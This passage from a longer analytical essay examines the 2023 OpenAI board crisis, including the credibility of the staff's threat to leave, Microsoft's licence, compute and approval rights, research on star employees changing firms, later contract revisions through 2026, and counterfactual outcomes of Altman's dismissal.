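
Fear that OpenAI would collapse overlaps with the financial motive, but someone could have that fear without caring much about money. Sutskever is the best example. He had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and in court he still described Altman's conduct as a "consistent pattern of lying". Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026) reports his testimony that he signed the staff's letter to try to keep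 the company from being destroyed, and CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* quotes him as saying, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed."

Sutskever also had about $4 billion at stake, so his account isn't impartial. But he already held that equity when he voted to dismiss Altman, and on Monday he wrote publicly that he would do everything he could "to reunite the company".

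Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". As more of his colleagues agreed, that outcome became more likely, and it made less sense for anyone to stay loyal to the board.

Some people signed under pressure from colleagues. Sohail reports that employees told Business Insider this, and The Irish Times reported that staff had pressed Sutskever to change his position over the weekend. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, agreed that the board should resign but refused to sign, and later said there had been pressure to sign. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, which gave him a grievance against the company, but his account matches the other employees' accounts.

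The pressure to sign probably grew during the day. Once 747 people had signed, only 23 names were missing, so those who hadn't signed were more noticeable than they had been at 500 signatures, and Altman might be their boss again by the end of the week. Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support him. The last couple of hundred signatures are therefore weaker evidence of a willingness to leave than the ones people gave overnight.

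There is less evidence about visas. A foreign employee whose right to stay in the United States depends on her job has more to lose if her employer collapses, and more reason to want another job lined up. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, extended his offer to any OpenAI employee on a US visa whose status might be at risk. Benioff evidently thought visas would worry some of the staff, but his offer doesn't show that anyone signed because of one.

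### Whether they would have gone

Many of the signatories did not want to work at Microsoft. A former employee who was still in touch with staff told Business Insider that the threat was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI. A current employee called Microsoft "the biggest and slowest" of the major technology companies. Others objected that they had left large corporations to work faster.

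OpenAI's staff also doubted that Microsoft would pay them in full. Sohail reports that Microsoft had committed only verbally to matching their compensation, and that one employee thought the company was unlikely to pay for the equity they would lose. Microsoft would also have had trouble with its own workforce. It had laid off more than 10,000 people that year and frozen salaries, and hundreds of its employees were reportedly furious at its promise to OpenAI's staff.

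SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, was more confident at the time that Microsoft would replace the lost equity with its own stock. It expected packages of more than $10 million for people who had been at OpenAI for several years, and dismissed the idea that they would join startups instead. Both this and the employee's prediction that Microsoft wouldn't pay were guesses.

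The interviews have other weaknesses as evidence. The people quoted were few and anonymous, and they spoke after Altman had won, when calling the threat a bluff carried no risk. They also still hoped to profit from OpenAI, or had friends who did.

Other evidence suggests that the threat was at least partly real. Dozens of people had announced their resignations before the letter existed. Lightcap, who signed it, was working out what the staff's equity would cost Microsoft. The Decoder reported that Nadella said OpenAI's employees were in the process of joining Microsoft, though he didn't explain what that involved.

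Employees who were reluctant to join Microsoft could still leave OpenAI. DailyAI reports that, according to insiders, employees were ready to act on their threat but intended to look for jobs at other AI startups. These jobs would have been easy to find. Mustafa Suleyman, the founder of the startup Inflection, publicly invited them to "come run with us", and an investor in OpenAI told the Financial Times that rivals were "crawling all over" its staff. The employees may have been bluffing about joining Microsoft but not about leaving OpenAI.

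If the board had held out, a large share of the researchers would probably have left within weeks, some to Microsoft and some elsewhere. It is much less likely that all 747 signatories would have gone.

The threat could work even though few people wanted to carry it out. Employers know that workers who vote to strike would generally prefer a raise, but they also have to consider what the workers will do if refused one. OpenAI's employees most wanted to stay at OpenAI under Altman. If the board refused to take him back, they would have had to choose between a damaged company whose board they had publicly called incompetent and a job elsewhere, probably alongside many of the same colleagues. An employee in the invented example would much rather have 100, but prefers 70 to 20 if 100 is unavailable.

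The directors could take the threat seriously without believing every signatory. If only one in three had left, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people. The researchers with the best offers would probably have gone first, and several of the people who led the work on GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, had already resigned.

On Monday the directors apparently meant to wait and see who left. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the Financial Times that the board was ready to test the employees' willingness to quit. But waiting was damaging even if nobody resigned. Customers were already approaching the AI companies Anthropic and Cohere in case the trouble at OpenAI continued, and investors were exploring legal action. By the time the directors knew whether the employees would leave, they might have lost much of what they were trying to protect.

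The directors gave way on Tuesday night, and Toner later testified that Microsoft's offer had made the threat more believable. But the employees stayed without getting everything their letter had demanded. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Hurd did not join the board. The directors may therefore have had more room to bargain than the 747 signatures suggested.

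## What a departing team can take and what it must find elsewhere

The 747 employees who signed the letter could resign at any time, but they owned very little of what they worked with. To build the most advanced AI models, a company needs skilled people and their unwritten know-how, model weights and code, data, compute, customers and capital. OpenAI's employees could take their skills anywhere. Almost everything else belonged to OpenAI or Microsoft, so how soon the employees could resume work depended on where they went.

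### People and know-how

A team that trains a large model learns many things that nobody writes down, such as which settings make a training run fail and which early results are misleading. Employees take this knowledge to their next jobs, although trade-secret law limits what they may do with it there. Each person knows only part of it, so a group that moves together to one firm preserves more of it than the same number of people leaving for different companies.

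Microsoft already had some of this knowledge. Under its contracts, it got OpenAI's "know-how" as well as its technology, and could place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra's account of Nadella's testimony. In an interview with On With Kara Swisher (2023), Nadella said Microsoft's engineers also built tools and infrastructure for OpenAI and tuned the low-level code that ran on its chips. These engineers knew a lot about running OpenAI's models, but it is less likely that they could have designed the next one.

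Some projects depended on Altman himself. OpenAI had been working on its own chips, separately from Microsoft, and SemiAnalysis judged that effort "effectively dead" without him and a few colleagues.

### Weights, code and data

OpenAI owned the weights of GPT-4, and employees who resigned had no right to take a copy. If they had started a new company, they would first have had to rebuild the model. SemiAnalysis estimated that this route would have set them back more than a year.

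Going to Microsoft would have been much quicker. SemiAnalysis wrote that Microsoft had full legal rights to the weights of GPT-4, its fine-tuned versions, and the image generator DALL-E 3. The team could have kept using the models it had built from its first day there.

Training a successor, though, also takes the code and data that produced the weights. SemiAnalysis did not know whether Microsoft had a legal right to these. It estimated that the team could have started almost where it left off if Microsoft had that right, and would have been delayed four to six months otherwise. SemiAnalysis published these estimates on the day the staff signed their letter and showed no calculations, so they are best read as informed guesses.

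OpenAI's data sat on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but a cloud company doesn't acquire any right to use its customers' files by storing them. The contract determined whether the new team could have trained a model on OpenAI's data.

### Compute

Microsoft owned the data centres, which OpenAI had a contractual right to use, and was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) dates the exclusivity to 2023 and GeekWire dates it to 2019, but by either account it applied when the board dismissed Altman. The directors could not simply have moved OpenAI's computing to Amazon or Google if they fell out with Microsoft.

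Microsoft's supply of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, was hard for anyone else to match. According to SemiAnalysis, Microsoft was buying more than 400,000 of them for the following year, and one supercomputer planned for OpenAI in Arizona would have more than 75,000. SemiAnalysis thought a new company would have had "tremendous difficulty" getting enough to build a successor to GPT-4 before Anthropic or Google did.

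Microsoft's computing supply was also limited. Nadella testified, GeekWire reported, that Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and that investing in OpenAI had meant taking scarce computing resources from its own AI teams. If Altman's team had joined Microsoft, the company would have had to divide its chips between the new group and what was left of OpenAI.

SemiAnalysis expected OpenAI to lose out on compute. It believed Microsoft had been planning to deliver far more than the contract required, and Microsoft could have redirected that surplus without breaking any promise. The firm also suggested that Microsoft's lawyers might recover capacity OpenAI was already using, which is much more speculative. Even without that, Microsoft might have given the employees who joined it some of the chips OpenAI had been counting on.

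### Customers and capital

OpenAI owned the ChatGPT name and held its users' accounts, so a new company would have had to win those users over. But many businesses bought access to OpenAI's models through Azure, which made them Microsoft's customers. Microsoft's licence let it sell OpenAI's technology, so it could have kept supplying them while the new team worked on a replacement.

Capital was probably the easiest thing to find. Khosla had offered to back a new company, and Microsoft could pay for a research group out of its ordinary budget. When Swisher asked how much funding Altman's group would get, Nadella replied that the beauty of anything inside Microsoft was that "I don't have to talk to you about it."

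A new company could have had the people and the money, but it would have lacked the model weights, the customers and, for some time, the compute. Microsoft could supply all three. Google had plenty of compute and money, but no rights to GPT-4.

### What Microsoft's licence allowed

On the Monday after the dismissal, Nadella said in interviews that Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI. He told CNBC (2023) that Microsoft had "all the capability to just do that on our own". He told Swisher that if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, Microsoft had the rights to continue the innovation as well as to serve the existing product. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he said.

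Nadella was trying to reassure customers, so he had reason to overstate Microsoft's independence. His claim about compute was plainly true, but his claim about people was weaker. When he listed Microsoft's strengths for CNBC, he named a leading large model, which it had through OpenAI, and a leading small model of its own. At trial he described the partnership as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and said Microsoft had been outsourcing much of its core development. He also told Swisher that any organisation ultimately comes down to its human capital.

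Microsoft had held a commercial licence since its first investment, of $1 billion, in 2019. By 2023 the licence was exclusive, although OpenAI kept the right to sell its own technology. Some later evidence suggests that the licence covered research methods as well as finished models. When the companies revised their agreement in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that its rights to the confidential methods used in developing models "will remain" for a further period, which implies that it already had them. The announcement did not mention training data.

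The licence also had limits. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that the earlier contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. If that term was in force in November 2023, it would have been awkward for a team that had spent years trying to build AGI and knew only OpenAI's methods. Microsoft could have argued, perhaps successfully for years, that the next model would fall well short of AGI.

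OpenAI's board also had the sole authority to declare that the company had achieved AGI. After such a declaration, Microsoft would have kept the existing models but lost access to later ones. In principle, the four directors could have threatened to make one. But GPT-4 fell far short of OpenAI's definition of AGI, so Microsoft would surely have challenged the declaration in court. The declaration would also have protected only future models, and OpenAI would have built few of those if its researchers had left.

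Models that the team built at Microsoft would presumably have belonged to Microsoft, so hiring the staff offered it something the licence did not.

### Microsoft's approval rights

Microsoft had no vote on who ran OpenAI, but it could block some of the directors' other choices. An OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court exhibits, lists the "Major Decisions" that needed investors' approval. They included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Investors voted in proportion to the money they had put in, and 85% of it came from Microsoft, so nothing on the list could pass without Microsoft's approval.

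The decisions that GeekWire describes as needing Microsoft's approval included merging with another company but not dismissing the chief executive. Toner testified that the directors discussed merging with Anthropic that weekend. Anthropic could have supplied a chief executive and researchers who knew how to train large models, both of which OpenAI was about to lose. But Microsoft would probably have had to consent, and it had little reason to hand its partner to a rival. Microsoft therefore weakened the directors' outside option through its approval rights, in addition to strengthening Altman's with its offer.

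*In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023) said that if Altman returned, he would probably have Nadella to thank. It appeared on Sunday morning, well before Nadella publicly offered anyone a job. Microsoft was already powerful because of what it supplied, and the job offer added to that.

### Whether performance moves with people

The staff's threat assumed that they would perform as well at Microsoft as they had at OpenAI. Research on other professions suggests that people who change employers often perform worse, although much depends on whom they move with and where they go.

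The best-known evidence comes from Wall Street. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed 1,052 stock and bond analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. They counted analysts as stars if *Institutional Investor* magazine had ranked them among the best in an industry in its annual poll of money managers.

Analysts suit this kind of study because little besides their employer changes when they switch banks. Most stay in New York, cover the same industry and write for the same clients. If their rankings fall after a move, the new employer is a likely cause. In the study's Wall Street interviews, 85% of people thought an analyst's performance did not depend on the bank.

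The data contradicted them. In the year after a move, 46% of the analysts did poorly. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. The researchers attributed this to what the analysts had left behind, such as assistants, databases, sales staff and colleagues who knew whom to call. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch spent three days trying to get information that his former assistant would have found in under an hour.

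In a later paper, *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) found that performance fell most among analysts who moved alone and those who went to banks with weaker resources. Those who moved between comparable banks did worse for two years. Analysts who took teammates with them showed no significant decline, in either the short or the long term, and neither did those who moved to a stronger bank.

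On this evidence, Microsoft was about as good a destination as OpenAI's staff could have found, because they would have moved together to a company with at least as much compute. A new company would have kept them together but with fewer resources, and a researcher who went alone to Salesforce would have lost both the team and the resources. Resources probably matter even more in AI than they did on Wall Street, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, while an analyst can still write a report at a poorly equipped bank.

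This comparison needs some caution because the analysts chose whether to move and whom to take, and a team that gets on well may be both more likely to leave together and more likely to succeed. The rankings also measured clients' opinions of analysts, which isn't quite the same as the quality of their work. The teams in the study were small groups of analysts, salespeople and traders, not most of a company's staff.

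Larger moves could go badly. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equities business took 70 people to County NatWest, the American securities arm of a British bank. Groysberg and colleagues write that most of the stars had left within two years because they could not rebuild their business. The head of the team resigned in 1992. Another British bank's investment arm, BZW, hired 40 of Drexel's analysts and salespeople and soon asked many of them to leave. These are only two anecdotes, and both teams came from a bank that had just failed, but they suggest that moving with colleagues is not enough if the new employer is hiring them to enter a business it doesn't know well.

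Later research has focused on colleagues. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What It Takes to Make ‘Star’ Hires Pay Off* reports that analysts performed better the more high-quality colleagues they had, and that such colleagues also made them less likely to leave. This helps explain why OpenAI's researchers cared so much about staying together. It also means a few resignations can lower the performance of those who remain and give them a reason to leave too.

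Other studies have looked at the company that does the hiring. According to IESE Insight, Matteo Prato and Fabrizio Ferraro found that newly hired stars can draw resources away from lower-status colleagues and hurt their performance. HEC Paris' *Research: Hiring a Superstar Can Backfire*, by John Mawdsley and his co-authors, likewise concludes that such hires often hurt performance, though less so in groups that were already strong. Microsoft had hundreds of AI researchers of its own in 2023, and had already diverted compute from them to OpenAI. Those researchers would have had good reason to resent several hundred better-paid newcomers who needed the same chips.

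Microsoft's investors do not seem to have worried about this. The company's market value rose by $56 billion on the news that it was hiring Altman, according to the introduction to Swisher's interview, whereas the share prices of the banks in the Wall Street study fell by 0.74% on average when they announced they had hired a star. Some of the rise probably reflected relief that Microsoft would not lose the benefit of its investment.

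### The arrangement with Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft did hire most of the roughly 70 employees of another AI company, Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi. Its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invited OpenAI's employees to join Inflection in November 2023. He and his co-founder Karén Simonyan also moved to Microsoft, where Suleyman was to run a new consumer AI division.

Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, of which some $620 million was for a non-exclusive licence to its models and the rest for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Microsoft did not buy the company, which kept ownership of its models but lost most of the people who had built them. Inflection used the money to repay its investors, appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI services to businesses.

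Microsoft got the team, and the licence gave it the right to use the weights and code that the team would otherwise have had to leave behind. Inflection's investors got their money back. In September 2024 Britain's competition regulator decided that the team, its know-how and the licence together made up enough of a business for the deal to count as a merger, which it then cleared.

Inflection's case differs from OpenAI's mainly because Inflection's board agreed. Microsoft needed a licence and wanted a promise not to sue, so Inflection had something to sell. OpenAI's directors had much less to offer or withhold, because Microsoft had licensed OpenAI's models years earlier. They might still have sued over the hiring, but they could not have demanded a fee like Inflection's $620 million for access to GPT-4.

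Inflection was also much cheaper, at around $9 million per employee. OpenAI's team would have cost an estimated $25 billion, or about $32 million for each of its 770 employees.

### How Microsoft's position had changed by late 2026

Two revisions to the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft since the crisis have made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, but they have also removed some of the obstacles Microsoft would have faced in building on OpenAI's work without OpenAI.

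The first revision came with OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI could not become a public benefit corporation without Microsoft's consent, and it needed to finish by the end of the year to secure an investment led by Japan's SoftBank. Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the new company, a stake it valued at roughly $135 billion. Its announcement of the terms lists no continuing veto over major decisions.

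Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now run through 2032 and include models made after AGI. Its rights to research methods last until 2030 or until a panel of independent experts confirms that OpenAI has achieved AGI, whichever comes first. OpenAI's board can no longer end Microsoft's access by declaring AGI itself. Microsoft may also pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI arrives, it must stay within limits on computing power, which the companies set well above what the leading models of 2025 had needed.

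A team that left OpenAI for Microsoft today would therefore have a clearer legal path than Altman's would have had in 2023. It would also find more colleagues who knew OpenAI's methods. Nadella testified that Microsoft will be entitled to place one employee at OpenAI for every ten people who work there. By spring 2026 Microsoft had launched three AI models of its own, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’*

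OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft for compute, which strengthens the board's position. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Six days after the restructuring closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company had relied on a single provider three years earlier and now had "compute certainty". If Microsoft hired a dismissed chief executive and his team, the board would at least have other suppliers.

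The second revision, in April 2026, made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to sell all its products through any cloud company, as Microsoft (2026) announced. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had agreements with Amazon and Google, but Microsoft's rights had restricted what it could sell through them.

The end of Microsoft's exclusivity could eventually give a departing team more destinations like the Microsoft of 2023. OpenAI is now free to license its technology to others, and a cloud company that had both the model weights and the chips would be an attractive one. But a cloud company can sell OpenAI's products without such a licence, and a board that wanted to avoid a repeat of 2023 would want to allow those sales without licensing the weights.

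OpenAI also has more than a research team. Its revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and departing staff can't take its customers with them. If most of its researchers resigned, it would still have a very large business for a while. That gives a board more time to replace people than it had in 2023, when OpenAI's value depended more on what its staff would build next.

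### Money for founders who leave

Two leaders at the centre of the crisis have since left OpenAI and raised large amounts of capital for new companies. Ilya Sutskever left in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence the next month. Mira Murati left that September and started Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025.

Safe Superintelligence had ten employees in September 2024, when it raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. Seven months later it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, from investors including Alphabet and Nvidia, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). The company had no revenue and had published almost nothing about its research, so investors were paying for Sutskever's reputation and whatever they had seen in private.

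In July 2026 Nvidia took a further stake in Safe Superintelligence that was to give the company ten times as much compute within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Press reports put the investment at $5 billion. Safe Superintelligence had already raised $7 billion, according to PitchBook figures cited in 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). Only 33 people on LinkedIn listed it as their employer.

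Murati's company raised $2 billion in its first round, in 2025. By September 2026 it was negotiating to raise another $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according to Dina's *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026). The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put the valuation under discussion at $40 billion or more.

Nvidia's role in both companies matters because it can provide chips as well as money, and in 2023 chips were probably harder for a new company to get. Safe Superintelligence had previously relied mainly on Google's processors, so it had found two large suppliers in two years. A dismissed AI executive in late 2026 would not need to join a company like Microsoft to get a large amount of compute, although these startups still had far less than OpenAI, which had committed $288 billion to Microsoft and Amazon alone.

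Money and chips did not make up for the lost time. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*). That was about a year and a half after the company started, which fits SemiAnalysis's estimate that starting afresh would have set Altman's team back more than a year. The comparison is imperfect because Murati took far fewer people with her and the company worked on other products first. Safe Superintelligence had not released anything after two years, but it had never planned to sell products early.

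Such a company is a comfortable outside option for a dismissed executive even if it takes years to catch up, but its staff can leave too. Стаценко reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that by November 2026 a third of Thinking Machines' team had left, some of them for Meta. Murati could raise money because of the people who had followed her from OpenAI, but she had no more power to keep them than OpenAI's board had.

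## Whether the offer decided the outcome

Toner's testimony is the best evidence that Microsoft's offer caused the dismissal to fail, because she was one of the people who had to decide whether to reinstate Altman. But the board was already under pressure when Nadella announced the offer, around midnight on Sunday, November 19. Brockman and several senior researchers had resigned, investors were pushing for Altman's return, and at least one attempt to negotiate it had failed.

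### The weekend before the offer

Altman told an audience at Davos in January 2024 that he did not consider going back until "some board members called me the next morning". *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'* (Pringle, 2024) reports the remark. The court exhibits fit his account. Altman was already on a call with the board when Nadella texted him on Saturday morning about his "one idea". Some directors had apparently raised Altman's return before Microsoft offered him anything.

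The talks broke down on Sunday. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged between that evening and Monday morning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration". He added that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it wouldn't work and that it was time to prepare for "plan b". Murati later told him that the directors were sure of their decision and wanted a new chief executive that night. Altman asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

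So the directors withstood the pressure of the first two days and appointed Shear. Two days later they took Altman back, which suggests that something important changed after Sunday night. The offer is an obvious explanation, but by the end of Monday 747 employees had also signed the letter, Sutskever had changed sides, and Khosla had called on Shear to quit. The dates alone can't show which of these mattered most.

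The directors also held out for almost two days after Nadella's announcement. The Irish Times reported that Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told staff late on Monday that talks would resume in the morning "when everyone's had a little more sleep".

The board may have known of Microsoft's plan before Nadella announced it. Microsoft had the papers for its new subsidiary ready on Saturday night. If "plan b" meant Microsoft, D'Angelo knew on Sunday that Altman had somewhere to go, and the board still chose Shear. Losing Altman alone to Microsoft was probably not enough to change the directors' minds. Losing most of the staff with him was a much bigger threat.

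Investor pressure is a weaker explanation for the change, because it had begun by Saturday and the investors had no vote. The pressure did grow on Monday, when someone at a venture fund said legal action "could come as soon as tomorrow", without saying what form a lawsuit would take.

Makanju gave employees the credit when she appeared with Altman at Davos, where he said the staff had threatened to "go somewhere else" even though leaving would have "torched everyone's equity". He did not mention that Lightcap had texted him and Nadella an estimate of what it would cost to pay them for that equity. Altman's account makes the threat look more selfless than it was and understates Microsoft's part in it.

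### What the directors told people

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed the document dismissing Altman, after preparing in secret. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request, with screenshots that came mostly from Murati. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he sent it as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

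The board's secrecy protected the vote but left everyone else unprepared. Toner testified that the board had no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers, according to Field and Lopatto. The directors also did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side or look at their personnel files.

The directors had also done little to check the memo. It suggested people they might talk to, but Sutskever recalled no discussion of doing so. He had written that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told him this, citing Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check with Lightcap. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

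The directors had more substantial reasons than their announcement suggested. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that former directors testified that they removed him for a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". McCauley said people at OpenAI had begun to copy Altman's lying, producing "a culture of deceit". Altman told the jury he believed he was trustworthy.

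Toner said that no single act had led to the dismissal. That made the decision hard to explain over a weekend, since any one example could look too small to justify firing a successful chief executive. On Sunday the board said that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company, but gave no examples. Toner did not give a fuller public account until May 2024. Fortune (2024) described it as an account of a "pattern of dishonesty". She said Altman had not told the board about the release of ChatGPT in advance and had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund.

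Nadella agreed in court that a lack of candor would be grounds for firing a chief executive, but he had never got the board to specify what Altman had done. He called the episode "amateur city", according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*. He also thought a director should have contacted him beforehand because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", Courthouse News reported. He later proposed mostly general business leaders as new directors because, he said, "I didn't think the challenge was safety", Luciano-Adams reported. Altman complained at Davos that the board had lacked accountability.

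Both men have an interest in blaming the board's conduct, because the worse the directors handled the dismissal, the less Microsoft's offer seems to have mattered. Sutskever's criticism carries more weight because he voted for the dismissal, although he also had to justify changing sides. He said the directors had rushed because they were inexperienced "in board matters", and told the jury that their legal advice "wasn't very good". He had not expected OpenAI's employees "to feel strongly either way". If the other directors shared that expectation, they would have seen little reason to plan for a revolt.

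### The search for a successor

Murati had provided much of the evidence against Altman, so the directors had some reason to expect her support. But she testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that she had been asking Altman to lead with clarity. The directors seem to have assumed that because she had serious complaints about Altman, she would defend his dismissal. They gave her less than a day to prepare for the job.

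According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision to dismiss Altman. Toner thought Murati could have done this herself by telling her team that her conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision. Instead, Toner said, Murati waited to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that the outcome depended on her.

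Murati describes her role differently, saying in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* quotes her as saying it would have "imploded". According to Field and Lopatto, she also testified that the board's process could not be trusted.

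Toner has a reason to blame Murati, who has her own reason to present herself as OpenAI's rescuer. But Murati's choice is important in both accounts, and she was working for Altman's return before Nadella announced anything. If she had defended the dismissal, employees would have heard that some of the complaints came from inside the company. That might not have won them over, but they would have found it harder to see the dismissal as the work of a few ill-informed outsiders.

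The board had trouble finding anyone else to run OpenAI. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, reportedly turned the job down. When the directors settled on Shear, Murati described him to Altman as "rando twitch guy" and said she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". The board had already failed to find a successor with much support inside OpenAI before Microsoft publicly offered anyone a job.

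### The approach to Anthropic

Sutskever said in his deposition that the idea of merging with Anthropic came up on Saturday or Sunday, and that he didn't know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei.

Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", with Toner probably the most. He said the discussions lasted "extremely briefly" and ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which he could not identify. Microsoft's right to approve a merger may have been one of them.

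If Sutskever's dates are right, the merger talks had failed before Monday's letter, and probably before Nadella's announcement. The directors therefore had no prospect of a replacement team when nearly all of their own staff threatened to leave. The talks may also have weakened the board's unity, because they gave Sutskever a second reason to worry about OpenAI's future without Altman.

### Sutskever's reversal

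Sutskever said he had signed the staff's letter to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. He told the court that his reversal was "a Hail Mary", Piedmont Exedra reported. In his deposition, he said that on the Saturday after the dismissal he had not been worried about losing his equity.

Murati thought Sutskever's signature would decide the matter. According to Field, she told Scott early on Monday that the board was close to resigning because "Ilya signed our petition". She was too optimistic, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had three of the four remaining votes.

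The directors disagreed about whether saving OpenAI was essential to its mission. The staff's letter accused them of saying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever confirmed under oath that Toner had told the executives something to that effect. Sutskever could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but at that point his answer was "definitely 'No'".

That difference may explain why he gave way first. Warnings that OpenAI would collapse mattered less to a director who thought the mission might survive a collapse. If the researchers had scattered, OpenAI's work on powerful AI might have slowed, which a director worried about safety could accept. A move to Microsoft would have let the work continue outside the nonprofit's control. This is probably why the offer affected Toner when earlier warnings had not.

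### The same dismissal without a destination firm

If Microsoft had kept to its Friday statement, supporting Murati and hiring nobody, the directors would still have explained themselves badly, and Murati would still have wanted Altman back. Altman could have taken Khosla's money or gone to another technology company, and the best researchers would have had plenty of offers.

Without Microsoft's offer, though, the staff would have found it harder to organise a joint departure. In the invented example of an employee's choice, with the tender offer in doubt and Microsoft matching her pay, she should leave once she expects about 22% of her colleagues to go. If a new company would take everyone but could not match their pay, the figure rises to about 44%. If her colleagues would scatter, so that leaving is worth only 40 to her however many go, it rises to about 67%. The percentages depend on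 the invented values, but they show how much more she would need to count on her colleagues leaving too.

Without Microsoft's offer, the crisis would most likely have unfolded more slowly. OpenAI would have lost many researchers over the following weeks, and the directors might have kept Shear in charge of a much weaker company. They might instead have taken Altman back on terms that suited them better, since they were apparently discussing his return on Saturday without pressure from a Microsoft offer.

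Microsoft's plan may even have delayed Altman's return. On Sunday he could reject D'Angelo's proposal knowing that Microsoft had a subsidiary ready for him. Without it, he might have accepted the proposal, and the directors might never have appointed Shear. This is uncertain because the texts do not give the proposal's terms, and Altman told Murati that night that he was "still willing to just walk away".

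### A well-explained dismissal with a destination firm

Suppose Microsoft had been just as interested in OpenAI's researchers, but the directors had prepared better. Without warning Altman, they could have written an account with specific examples, found a successor willing to defend it, and briefed Nadella properly as soon as they had dismissed Altman. Interviewing everyone named in Sutskever's memo, however, would have risked the leak he feared.

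Such a detailed account might have made Nadella more cautious, because it would have made publicly hiring Altman within three days riskier. But he would still have feared losing the researchers to a competitor, so he might have offered them jobs anyway if they began to leave.

An explanation from the board would have changed some employees' minds but not others'. People who signed the letter because the directors seemed to be wrecking OpenAI for no stated reason might have waited. Those who cared mainly about their equity would have wanted to know whether the tender offer would go ahead. Others would have read the evidence and disagreed with the board. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the dismissal for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that Altman's behavior "did not mandate removal", though OpenAI did not publish a full report.

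A better-prepared board would probably have had a better chance of keeping Altman out, even with Microsoft ready to hire. It could have kept Murati on its side or found someone else the staff would accept, and given Nadella a reason to hold back. Without Microsoft's offer, the actual board would have faced a less united staff, but it would still have had no convincing successor and no public case for the dismissal. The offer very probably made the directors give in sooner and more completely, but there is little reason to think the dismissal would have succeeded without it.

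## How an outside option changes the board's choice

Economists had spent decades studying how employees' ability to leave limits an employer's power before OpenAI's directors faced the problem. They start from the premise that a company can own machines, patents and model weights but not the people who use them.

### Control over assets and control over people

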